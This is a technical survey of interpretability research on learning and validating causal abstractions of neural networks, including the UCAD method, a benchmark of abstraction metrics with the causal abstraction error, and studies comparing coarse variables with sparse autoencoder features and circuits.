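Lopez and colleagues had already used this kind of likelihood to find influences between genes. Saulus and colleagues added the anchor constraint and connected the score to causal abstraction. For each intervention, one can measure the abstraction error by comparing the factors computed from the network's actual activations with the high-level model's prediction. If the learned formulas do not change too steeply, the average squared difference has an upper bound that falls linearly as the score S rises.

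The bound covers the average error, not the worst case. It can also be loose, because its constant may grow quickly when factors influence one another in a long chain.

### Tests with known factors

Saulus and colleagues first generated artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. Every system had anchors, and they gave UCAD the correct number of factors. They trained many versions with different settings and, for each system, kept the one with the best validation score among those that met the constraints. They then paired the learned factors with the true ones and averaged the absolute correlations.

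In the 13 settings where the theory predicts recovery up to scale and zero point, the average correlation was 0.83, and the settings ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. A perfect method would reach 1. To put this in context, the researchers randomly rotated the factors, which mixes them together. They report these baselines for six of the settings:

| Factors compared | Range of average correlations |
|---|---|
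| Learned factors, not rotated | 0.73–0.93 |
| True factors rotated | 0.64–0.70 |
| Learned factors rotated | 0.58–0.65 |

UCAD averaged 0.81 in these six settings, roughly halfway between the baselines and a perfect score. It therefore finds more than an arbitrary mixture of the right factors, but a correlation of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds because the baselines are already well above zero.

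In one of the simplest settings, with 16 variables and only linear formulas, UCAD's three learned factors together determined the true ones exactly, but the average correlation was only 0.88 because UCAD had partly mixed the factors. The uniqueness theorem applies to exact solutions, and the search does not always reach one.

When both sets of formulas were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63. This is expected because a non-linear re-coding can lower a correlation without losing information. A coefficient that also detects non-linear relations gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64.

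Saulus and colleagues left out interventions in only one setting, a linear system with 64 variables, and this made little difference. The correlation was 0.83 without interventions and 0.81 with them. Lopez and colleagues had shown why observations can be enough. If every factor has at least two parents and no hidden variable influences several of the observed ones, the statistical dependencies between variables usually reveal the direction of influence.

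### Networks that test divisibility by 6

The only trained networks in the study are five small multilayer perceptrons, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each network takes the six digits of a number below one million and outputs whether the number is divisible by 6. The networks are almost always right. People usually solve this task by checking that the last digit is even and that the digits sum to a multiple of 3.

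Saulus and colleagues recorded all 96 hidden neurons on 200,000 inputs. They also overwrote each neuron in turn with values it had taken on other inputs, which gave another 48,000 recordings. They then fitted UCAD with three factors and compared the factors with properties of the input number. They used divisibility by 5, 7 and 11 as controls because these properties are irrelevant to the task.

Overall, the match was 0.72 for the relevant properties and 0.07 for the controls, measured with the coefficient that detects non-linear relations. The results for individual properties are more informative. Each value is for the best-matching factor, averaged over the five networks.

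| Property of the number | Match, including non-linear relations | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The overall value of 0.72 is hard to reconcile with these figures, since the best matches for 2, 3 and 6 average only 0.58.

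The match with divisibility by 2 is strong evidence that UCAD found something related to the task without any labels, but the evidence for a separate "divisible by 3" variable is weak. Every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 3, so a variable that recorded only the network's final answer would have a correlation of 0.63 with divisibility by 3. A factor that matches the answer at 0.55 could match divisibility by 3 at about 0.34 without containing any other information about it, and the observed value is 0.32. Comparison with the irrelevant primes cannot rule this out, because divisibility by those primes is almost unrelated to the answer.

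The digit sum did barely better than divisibility by 5. Saulus and colleagues point out that a poor match does not necessarily mean that UCAD failed, because the networks may use another procedure, perhaps one that works only for numbers below one million. This makes the method hard to evaluate on trained networks, where nobody knows the correct high-level model in advance.

The guarantees also apply only loosely here. The input is a hidden common cause because the digits are not among the 96 variables. UCAD learned from interventions on single neurons, but the researchers did not test whether changing a learned factor changed the network's answer as predicted. They leave such steering experiments to future work. The divisibility results therefore show that some factors are meaningful, but not that they are causally valid.

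### Methods that need a target or linear models

Zhu, Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction*, also learn a high-level model without information about its variables. Many abstractions can be causally consistent, including trivial ones, so they add a second objective that favours high-level variables that capture most of the variation in the detailed system. This objective resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. According to Saulus and colleagues, the method requires linear models and allows each low-level variable to belong to only one high-level variable. UCAD has neither restriction, but it needs anchors.

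Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, start from a known target and learn one or more of its high-level causes. They use shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable instead of replacing its value. Their method minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between what the detailed system does after a shift and what the high-level model predicts. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, and a target that does not influence its causes, they prove that an exact solution with one cause exists and is unique up to scale.

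One of their experiments simulates a ball that rolls between two valleys, with the final valley as the target. The learned cause gives most weight to the ball's position and velocity around the time it reaches the hump between the valleys. The ball's position just before the end would predict the outcome better, but a push then would come too late to change it. Like the causal information bottleneck, the method therefore selects what controls the target, not merely what predicts it.

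Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended the approach to non-linear maps and applied it to trained controllers for a pendulum and a table-tennis robot. They added small random shifts to the controllers' actions and looked for the patterns that most affected the total reward. The micro-variables were actions and states of the environment, so the results explain the controllers' behaviour but not their internal computations. One could use a network's neurons as micro-variables and its output as the target, but this would give the causes of that output rather than a general model of how the network's variables interact.

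Other methods need more information about the high level. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) shows how to learn a high-level model from low-level data, but a researcher must supply causal constraints and, in the basic version, the groups of variables to merge. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda and Magliacane, 2024) covers the linear case with a method that, as Saulus and colleagues note, needs data from both levels.

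### The distance to language models

The divisibility networks have about 4,100 parameters each, while the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million. A single layer of GPT-2 has 768 activations per token, eight times as many as UCAD's 96 variables. Size alone may not be the main obstacle, because the compute needed for a training step grows only in proportion to the number of neurons times the number of factors. Lopez and colleagues also applied a similar method to thousands of variables.

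Choosing the number of factors is harder. The theory assumes this number is known, and Saulus and colleagues have yet to study what happens when it is wrong. UCAD also assumes fewer factors than neurons, whereas the superposition hypothesis holds that language models represent more features than they have neurons. A few factors might still be enough for one narrow task. Attention adds another difficulty, because the text determines which earlier tokens strongly influence a given position. A sparse table of influences that fits one sentence may therefore be wrong for another.

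## Whether information scores can tell valid from invalid abstractions

UCAD's results on the divisibility networks were hard to judge because nobody knew the correct high-level model. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux and colleagues, July 2026) avoided this problem by using systems with an agreed high-level explanation. It tested whether more than thirty scores could distinguish that explanation from deliberately broken ones. Both versions of the information bottleneck did poorly, and only scores based on causal abstraction were reliable.

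### Ten systems and their broken versions

| System | Low level | High level | One broken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 simulated particles | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | Density too high for the ideal gas law |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two populations | Animals meet only their neighbours on a grid |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 diffusing particles | Heat equation | Diffusion coefficient of zero |
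| Heat in two dimensions | 16 × 16 vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Coefficient ten times too large |
| Magnet | Atoms with spins | Rigid grid of spins | Coupling between spins doubled |
| Two-bit adder | Single wires | Arithmetic on small integers | OR in place of XOR |
| Half-adder | Transistor voltages | Logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
| MOS 6502 processor | Transistors | Logic gates or machine instructions | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |
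| Gene network | Gene activity in six cells | One gene's signal switches on another gene next door | Map points to the wrong cells |
| Transformer | Activations | Program that ranks three numbers | Ranks reversed |

The researchers wrote each abstraction map τ by hand. In the half-adder, τ maps voltages between −0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and voltages between 4.5 and 5.5 to 1. In several other systems, including the gas and the processor, the simulator already outputs the macro-variables, such as pressure or register contents, and τ leaves them unchanged.

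Most broken versions have a wrong high-level rule, added noise, or conditions in which the rule no longer holds. Some are subtle, such as an adder whose high-level model inverts the internal carry and then compensates for it, so the final sum is still right.

The candidate scores fall into four families. Observational scores compare the ordinary outputs of the two models, for example by their mean squared error. Functional scores compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change. Information-theoretic and representational scores include the information bottleneck, the causal information bottleneck and probe accuracy. Causal scores, which include IIA and dynamic causal consistency, compare the models under interventions. Dynamic causal consistency is related to the ε-machine but more practical, and requires that micro-states in the same macro-state also share a macro-state one step later.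 The candidates did not include effective information or Ψ.

### Accepting the right explanation and rejecting the wrong one

Méloux and colleagues converted every score to an error between 0 and 1. A score passes if it gives a valid explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least 0.15. They chose these thresholds after seeing how the scores behaved on the same systems, which may favour the scores that did well.

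They then calculated three summary figures. Precision is the share of rejected explanations that are broken, and recall is the share of broken explanations that a score rejects. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the thresholds, is the probability that a randomly chosen broken explanation gets a higher error than a randomly chosen valid one, so 0.5 is chance.

Causal abstraction scores had the highest AUROC, and the researchers could calculate them for the widest range of systems. The two bottleneck scores gave high errors even to valid explanations. Some other scores had reasonable precision but low recall, so their rejections were mostly right but they missed many broken explanations. Probing has a special weakness when the macro-variables are continuous measurements that τ leaves unchanged, such as the pressure of the gas, because all samples then count as having the same label and the probe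 automatically reaches maximum accuracy.

The researchers tested one functional score, Sobol indices, with fewer samples than it needs on several systems. They therefore warn against concluding from its poor results that it is uninformative.

### Why the bottleneck rejects valid explanations

Méloux and colleagues attribute the bottleneck's high errors to details of the data's distribution that have nothing to do with causal consistency. Their conversion formula shows one way this happens. It adds βH(Y) to the bottleneck Lagrangian and divides by the largest value the result can take:

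error = [I(X; T) − β I(Y; T) + βH(Y)] / [H(X) + βH(Y)]

If a wire copies a fair random bit X to an output Y, and T is an exact copy of X, then T describes the wire as accurately as possible. All the entropies and mutual informations are 1 bit, so the error is 1/(1 + β). With β = 1 the error is 0.5, the same as for a constant T, which carries no information about the wire. The correct description passes the 0.10 threshold only if β is at least 9, because the formula penalises T for keeping a bit that the explanation needs.

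The conversion is part of the problem. The bottleneck ranks descriptions of the same data, and its best attainable value differs between systems, so no fixed threshold can suit all of them. The causal bottleneck uses a similar conversion and also penalizes every bit that T keeps, so measuring relevance by intervention doesn't remove the problem. Comparing a score's values on the valid and broken versions of a single system would be fairer.

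### Six controlled failures

Méloux and colleagues made this fairer comparison in six further experiments. In each, they calculated every score on 100 runs of the valid version and 100 of the broken version, then tested whether the two sets of values differed significantly.

| Failure | What the system does | What the explanation assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden cause | A resource r multiplies the final number of prey by 1 + γr | Only the starting populations matter |
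| 2. XOR leak | y = m OR (a XOR b) | y = m |
| 3. Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 |
| 4. Spurious step | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 |
| 5. Unreachable state | y = 1 if m is at least 2 | y = 1 if m is at least 1 |
| 6. Missing step | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 |

The explanation's output is right as long as nobody intervenes. In the fourth experiment, x = 1 gives m = 3 and y = 5 in both the system and the explanation. If someone overwrites m with 7, the system's output stays at 5, while the explanation predicts 11. In the sixth, the reverse happens, and the system's output rises to 11 while the explanation predicts 5. In the fifth, the two rules differ only at m = 1, which appears only if someone sets it, because the inputs produce only m = 0 or m = 2.

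No observational, functional or information-theoretic score consistently separated the valid versions from the broken ones. In the last four experiments, the bottleneck's relevance term could not separate them because it compares the two models' outputs on ordinary inputs, which are the same whether the explanation is valid or broken.

Ψ and closure would have a more basic problem with these four failures, because both are calculated from the detailed system and the macro-variable, without the high-level model's equations. Replacing m = 2x with m = 3x in the explanation therefore can't change either score. The scores might show that m is a promising variable, but someone would still have to propose an equation for it and test that separately.

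### The XOR leak

The second experiment shows how an omitted variable can matter although every check on the explanation's own variables succeeds. The explanation is that x determines m, and m determines y. The system has two more variables, a and b, which the explanation treats as irrelevant. Both are 0 in normal operation. In the valid version they have no connection to y. In the broken version, y = m OR (a XOR b):

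| m | a | b | a XOR b | Actual y | Predicted y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Changing x or m leaves a and b at 0, so the experimenter sees only the first and fifth rows, where the prediction is right. Swapping m between inputs therefore gives an IIA of 1. Deleting a and b by setting them to 0 changes nothing, since they are already 0, and setting both to 1 doesn't expose the leak either. The prediction fails only when m is 0 and exactly one of the omitted variables is 1, so flipping a alone reveals the leak only if m is 0. If all three values are random, a quarter of tests fail, and ten tests miss the leak about 6% of the time.

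Trained networks may well contain such paths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that components outside a circuit can still handle edge cases or make the computation more robust, so it matters how a test perturbs them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tested its circuits with mean ablation, which fixes the excluded parts at their average values. In the XOR example, that would hold a and b at 0 and miss the leak. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The sparse transformers' circuits were not fully faithful by that standard, and in early results, meeting just one of its two conditions was much harder than passing the mean ablation test.

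### The causal abstraction error

Méloux and colleagues proposed a score of their own, the causal abstraction error (CAE), which includes a test of omitted variables. For a macro-intervention ν and a matching micro-intervention μ, it compares the high-level model's result with the summary of the low-level result:

CAE = average of D(high-level state after ν, τ(low-level state after μ))

D measures how much the two states differ, for example by squared error. Its average measures how far the diagram is from commuting and, unlike IIA, can include intermediate variables as well as outputs.

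There are two ways to choose the interventions. Top-down sampling starts with the high-level model:

1. Choose at random how many macro-variables to set, and which ones.
2. Give each a value drawn uniformly from its range.
3. Pick a micro-state that τ maps to those values, and impose it on the low-level system.

Bottom-up sampling sets micro-variables directly and uses τ to find the corresponding macro-intervention. Bottom-up and top-down sampling both give zero error if the abstraction is exact, but their estimates can differ if it isn't. When the researchers reversed the rule for the gene network, top-down sampling gave a higher error because it directly sampled the abstract states that reveal the mistake.

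The uniform draw resembles the one in effective information, but it is less of a problem here because an exact abstraction has a CAE of zero under any distribution. The choice of distribution affects only the size of the error for inexact abstractions. Picking the micro-state at random also handles ambiguous macro-variables, since merging states with different effects produces errors for at least some picks.

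The unmapped-variable test adds a possible target, a dummy variable that stands for everything τ leaves out. When the sampler selects it, the experimenter overwrites the omitted micro-variables with noise and changes nothing in the high-level model. If the omitted variables are irrelevant, the results still agree. Continuous variables get Gaussian noise, integers change by −1, 0 or 1, and Boolean variables get a fresh random value.

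Both sampling versions of CAE separated valid from broken abstractions in all six experiments. Without the unmapped-variable test, both missed the hidden cause and the XOR leak, the two failures that involve omitted variables.

IIA succeeded only in the fourth and fifth experiments. It failed in the first two because swaps never intervene on the omitted variables. It failed in the third because each model receives its own value of m from the source input. With a base of x = 0 and a source of x = 3, the system gets m = 6 and the explanation gets m = 9, and both output 9. It is debatable whether this should count against IIA. The explanation describes the same variable in different units, and multiplying m by 1.5 in τ would make it exact, but in a trained network nobody knows the right units in advance.

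The other two results are the opposite of what the usual definition of IIA implies. Under that definition, IIA should miss the fifth failure, because no input produces m = 1, and catch the sixth, because swapping m changes the system's output but not the explanation's prediction. The discrepancy probably comes from how the benchmark implements IIA.

### A score that measures degrees of failure

CAE can also measure how badly an explanation fails, as in the gas simulation. At low density, where particles rarely interact, the ideal gas law predicted pressure with an error of 0.023 and the van der Waals equation with an error of 0.014. As density rose, the ideal gas law's error increased steadily. The error of the van der Waals equation, which accounts for particles' size and attraction, stayed below 0.05 up to a higher density. Both had failed by a density of about 0.45 in the simulation's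 units. Changing the exponent on temperature in the ideal gas law from 1 to 0.5 raised the error to about 0.7.

Small differences in the score mean less. Méloux and colleagues say that the van der Waals equation is slightly more faithful at low density in most conditions, but in their figures it has the lower error only when predicting pressure. The ideal gas law has the lower error for volume (0.040 against 0.052) and temperature (0.028 against 0.044). Each value comes from only ten samples, so none of the rankings is reliable.

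They also prove a bound on the error of chained abstractions. If gates approximate a processor's transistors, and instructions approximate the gates, then the error of going straight from transistors to instructions is at most the sum of the other two errors. The bound requires compatible ways of sampling interventions at each level, and D must be the total variation distance.

### How many interventions are enough

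For most systems, 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation nearly every time. The gas needed more because its measurements are noisier.

Rare errors in an explanation take more interventions to find. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a sequence of length ℓ, for lengths from 2 to 15. The wrong explanation gave the first number the highest rank whenever it was the smallest, and was otherwise correct. This error occurs in one sequence out of ℓ, and detecting it reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions, or 38 at length 15. Transformer size had no further effect. By the same logic, an error that occurs on one input in a thousand takes about 3,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of appearing.

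The figure of 30 can also mislead for another reason. It comes from comparing repeated measurements of a valid and a broken explanation, and a researcher with a single candidate has no valid version for comparison. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that scores of this kind need confidence intervals. For an error between 0 and 1, measured on n independent interventions, Asiaee's simplest 95% interval is

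measured error ± √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 30 interventions, the margin is 0.25. Distinguishing an error of 0.10 from one of 0.15 with this formula would take about 3,000 interventions. The formula is conservative, and tighter ones exist for pass/fail tests, but even 30 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Thirty interventions are therefore too few to show that an error is small, though they can reveal a very large one.

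The interval is valid only if the researcher fixes n beforehand. A researcher who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs a wider interval. Asiaee provides such intervals and applies them to circuits in GPT-2 small, where some apparent differences between methods lack statistical support. The fidelity score also depends on the interventions. Swapping each variable with 10% probability tests a weaker claim than swapping each with 50% probability, so researchers should report how they chose the swaps along with the score.

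### Limits of the benchmark

Méloux and colleagues designed both the tests and the winning score, CAE, which could have biased the result. CAE's success is also unsurprising because it measures what the benchmark uses to define a valid explanation, namely whether the explanation's interventions match those of the system. It is more informative that the other scores are poor substitutes for CAE and that leaving out the unmapped-variable test visibly worsens the results.

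Some of the broken versions are also broken only by a particular standard. In the fifth experiment, one explanation counts as broken because it makes a wrong prediction about a state that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues define τ only on activations that inputs produce, so on their view both explanations could be valid. One of the changes to the predator-prey system adds random variation to births without altering the average. Whether that invalidates equations for the average populations depends on what the equations are used for.

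The evidence for the unmapped-variable test comes mostly from the two experiments designed to require it. In nearly all ten main systems, there is nothing for the test to perturb because the researchers either mapped each low-level variable or declared it internal. It makes sense to exempt the half-adder's internal wires, for example, because they carry the signal from input to output, so overwriting them would change the answer even though the explanation is correct. But a trained network has many neurons that no explanation mentions, and researchers have no list of which ones carry the signal and which should be irrelevant. A sensible rule might be to perturb the omitted neurons in the same layer as the mapped ones and let later layers run normally. Without some such rule, a researcher could avoid the test by calling every inconvenient neuron internal.

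Perturbing omitted variables can also make a valid explanation look worse. In the fifth experiment, the perturbations sometimes pushed the system into abnormal states, which raised the valid version's error and made it harder to tell apart from the broken version.

Only one of the ten systems is a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr wrote its weights directly from the ranking program, without any training on data. Its variables therefore have clean, known locations. *MIB* (2025) is more realistic, with four tasks on five language models, but trained models lack a complete explanation that everyone accepts.

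Finally, CAE tests a map that someone has already chosen, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass, as in the non-linear representation dilemma. Their maps assign each micro-variable to at most one macro-variable, which limits how contrived a map can be. That restriction would also exclude rotated layers and most sparse autoencoder latents, unless a researcher first re-describes the layer, which restores the freedom to contrive a map.

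### Proposing candidates instead of judging them

The benchmark shows that a good bottleneck score is not evidence of validity. It provides much less evidence about whether such a score can help find valid variables. To find variables, an information objective compares many possible maps for one system. Among the broken versions of the ten main systems, only the gene network version that points to the wrong cells has a wrong map. The rest keep the right macro-variables and change something else.

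A direct test would score many maps of a single system with the bottleneck, Ψ or effective information, fit the best high-level model to each map, and measure that model's CAE. If the top-ranked maps had clearly lower errors than randomly chosen ones, the score would be useful for proposing candidates, even if no threshold separated valid maps from invalid ones. This may not always happen, since effective information favoured an ambiguous merge in the four-state system.

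Méloux and colleagues suggest using CAE itself as the search objective. This would optimize for the right property, but the search could then overfit the sampled interventions, as distributed alignment search can. It is safer to search with a different score and keep CAE for checking the results. Checking takes little compute for small networks, since 20 candidates with 3,000 interventions each require 60,000 runs. But if a check wrongly passes 5% of broken explanations, on average one of 20 broken candidates will get through, so researchers need to retest any passing candidate with fresh interventions.

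## Whether the variables match the features researchers study

A high-scoring, causally valid variable might still have nothing to do with the features, circuits and concept directions that interpretability researchers describe. A single correlation would not settle the matter, because a large network contains so many directions that some of them will correlate with almost any concept. Four kinds of evidence would support a match:

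- The variable agrees with a known concept, and much better than it agrees with concepts that are irrelevant to the task. One of UCAD's factors in the divisibility networks passed this test for divisibility by 2.
- The variable reappears when the search starts again from different random values.
- Changing the variable changes the network's output in the way the concept predicts.
- The matched variables together cover most of the computation. A variable can pass the other three tests and still account for a tiny part of what the network does.

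As of December 2026, no published study appears to have maximised effective information, Ψ or closure on a language model's activations and compared the result with sparse autoencoder features, known circuits or concept directions. It is therefore unknown whether variables found this way match the features researchers study.

### Studies that come close

Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, adapts effective information to circuits in language models. If a matrix J describes how a circuit's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs, the estimate is

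EI ≈ ½ log det(I + αJᵀJ)

where α is the size of the imagined interventions relative to the noise. The emergence of the circuit is this value minus the sum of the same values for its components. Krasnovsky tried the score on a toy circuit with six nodes and left tests on language models for later. The method also needs a circuit as its input, so it could grade circuits that researchers already know but could not find new ones.

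Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy in large language models between attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. They recorded the size of each head's output while each model wrote 100-token answers, then estimated the synergy and redundancy of every pair of heads. Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B this pattern was absent at the start of training. Adding noise to the 25% most synergistic heads lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones.

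An information measure can thus identify important parts of a language model, although depth may explain some of the difference, since the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers. But a ranking of heads is not a macro-variable, so this result gives no variable to compare with a feature.

The closest work on a pretrained language model is *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026), which builds coarse variables out of sparse autoencoder features. It looks in Gemma-2-9B for belief states like those Shai and colleagues found in small transformers. The method groups latents whose directions lie near a common low-dimensional subspace, then fits a triangle, or its equivalent with more corners, to the group's activity. Each corner would stand for a hidden state of the text, and a position inside the triangle would stand for a mixture of beliefs.

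A group of latents can fill a triangle without representing a mixture if each latent covers its own region. Levinson therefore tested whether the position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. Of 13 candidate groups, with 4 to 26 latents each, five passed on at least one of two sets of examples. None of three random groups passed. One of the five seemed to track grammatical person (first, second or third), and Levinson tested whether pushing the activations towards one of its corners changed the text as predicted. It scored 0.42, while the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, so the causal evidence is modest. Levinson chose the variables by their geometry rather than by an information score, and they can't serve as an independent check on autoencoder features because they are made of them.

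A revised version of the benchmark by Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, compares coarse states with a known answer. Small transformers learned sequences from a hidden Markov model with four states. X sorted their activations into four clusters and measured how far the transitions between clusters diverged from the true ones:

| How easily the tokens reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled states |
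|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy case, an untrained network gave almost the same coarse states as a trained one, so finding these states was not evidence of learning. Only the moderate case showed a clear benefit from training. Adding a sparse autoencoder did not improve recovery of the transitions, but X tested only one small autoencoder, trained for two passes through the data.

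### Features that change from run to run

Sparse autoencoder features are themselves a contested standard for comparison. Training starts from random values, so two runs on the same activations can learn different sets of features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which two runs on Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their features. A macro-variable that matches a feature from one run may therefore match none from another.

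Delisle and Tan found that the most important features were less stable across runs than features chosen at random. They ranked features by how much deleting each one worsened the model's predictions, and counted a feature as shared if the other run's dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, on average, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

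The cause is massive activations, a few enormous values that appear mainly at certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, these values put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and the activation to rebuild is (10, 0). One autoencoder might use a single feature along (1, 0). Another might use two features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 8.33. Their second components cancel, so both autoencoders rebuild the activation exactly. If someone deletes one of the two features, the second components no longer cancel, and the reconstruction becomes (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67). The deleted feature looks extremely important, but much of the damage comes from an error in the second coordinate, where the original activation was zero.

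Massive activations also inflate explained variance, the usual measure of coverage. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from between 4 and 39.5% to between 73 and 99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, however, the share of features that reappeared stayed between 44 and 68%, so a large part of each dictionary still depends on the random start. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces spanned by the features recur much more reliably than the features themselves. A comparison with macro-variables should therefore use subspaces as well as single directions.

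An information-based search could fail for the same reason. NIS+ limits reconstruction error. If a similar limit applied to the whole activation vector, and one direction held 99.9% of the variance, an encoder could easily meet the limit by keeping only that direction.

### Features that matter, but not enough

The evidence that features affect the output is mixed. Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained autoencoders on models of artificial languages and found features that correlated with properties of the input but did not always influence the computation. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) selected features by the effect of deleting them and found that about 251 per model accounted for a substantial part of the causal effect on the model's choice of emotion.

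The largest test concerns single-token features, which are useful because they respond almost entirely to one word or its variants, so nobody has to guess what they represent. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six models and three families of autoencoders. They deleted single-token features one at a time and measured the change in the corresponding word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Deletion lowered the logit by a statistically significant amount in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer.

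"Necessary" is a strong word for this result. Deleting a feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.52 for numbers but only 0.06 for ordinary nouns, which made up half of the sample. With the LlamaScope autoencoders, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96 to 98% of the time. The way Cho and colleagues selected features for the causal tests also makes a positive result more likely. They chose features whose directions resembled the model's input vector for a word. GPT-2 and the Gemma models use the same vectors to score words at the output, so removing such a direction in a late layer should lower the word's score almost automatically.

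The differences between autoencoder families were larger than those between model sizes within a family. Whether a feature seems to matter therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder was trained.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a task in which the model must name the receiver rather than the giver. By swapping the outputs of individual attention heads between prompts, Munigety recovered the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already described, in which heads in layers 9 and 10 copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the last position and picked out fifteen features that each responded to a particular name.

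Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the matching name by about 0.7 logits. The average preference for the correct name over the wrong one was 3.73 logits. The features contribute to the answer but are rarely necessary for a correct one, since the model was still correct on 98% of prompts with all fifteen removed.

The fifteen features explained 31% of the variance in the activations, while the full autoencoder explained 99.7%. Neither figure measures how much of the computation the features cover, because some of the variance has nothing to do with choosing a name, and a small part of it could determine the whole answer. A better measure would be how much of the 3.73-logit preference remains when only the fifteen features keep their values.

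Two further results count against choosing features by how selectively they respond. The most selective name features tended to have the weakest causal effects (correlation −0.56). When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still responded to their names but had much less influence on the output, while the circuit's main head kept nearly all of its effect.

The standard that known circuits provide also depends on how they are evaluated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that evaluating only which components send information can make many different sets of connections look like one faithful circuit, while evaluating the individual connections reveals the differences. The paper likens this to causal emergence, in which a coarse description also hides detail. A macro-variable could match a circuit at one level of detail but not at the other.

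### Counting the directions that matter

If only some features influence the output, one can ask how many separate directions of influence a layer has. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define this number as follows. Let J be the matrix that describes how the output logits respond to small changes in the layer. Average JᵀJ over many texts and take the eigenvalues λᵢ, which give the strength of influence along each of a set of perpendicular directions. After scaling them to sum to 1, the causal dimensionality is

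κ = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Two equally influential directions give κ = 2. If one has 90% of the influence and the other 10%, κ is only 1.38.

Calculating this directly was too expensive, so they counted autoencoder features whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold so that 2% of the smallest dictionary qualified. The dictionaries came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features | Growth |
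|---|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to some text | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6× |
| Features above the causal threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35× |

A much larger dictionary thus contains many more active features but relatively few more that individually affect the output. Sarkar and Deka fitted a curve to the counts and estimated that about 1,990 of the layer's 2,304 dimensions are causal. This estimate means little because its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, which includes impossible values above 2,304.

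The controls also weaken the idea that the count identifies real variables. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one, the number of "causal" features rose from 328 to 3,040. The random encoder switched on nearly every feature, and each then acted through a decoder direction that the model responds to. In an artificial system with 50 known causal directions, the autoencoders recovered none of them in 24 runs. Sarkar and Deka had required in advance that the slow growth hold at four of five thresholds, but it held at only three. The growth was also slow only when all dictionaries had the same average number of active features. Without this restriction, the largest dictionary had 28,801 features above the threshold instead of 1,427.

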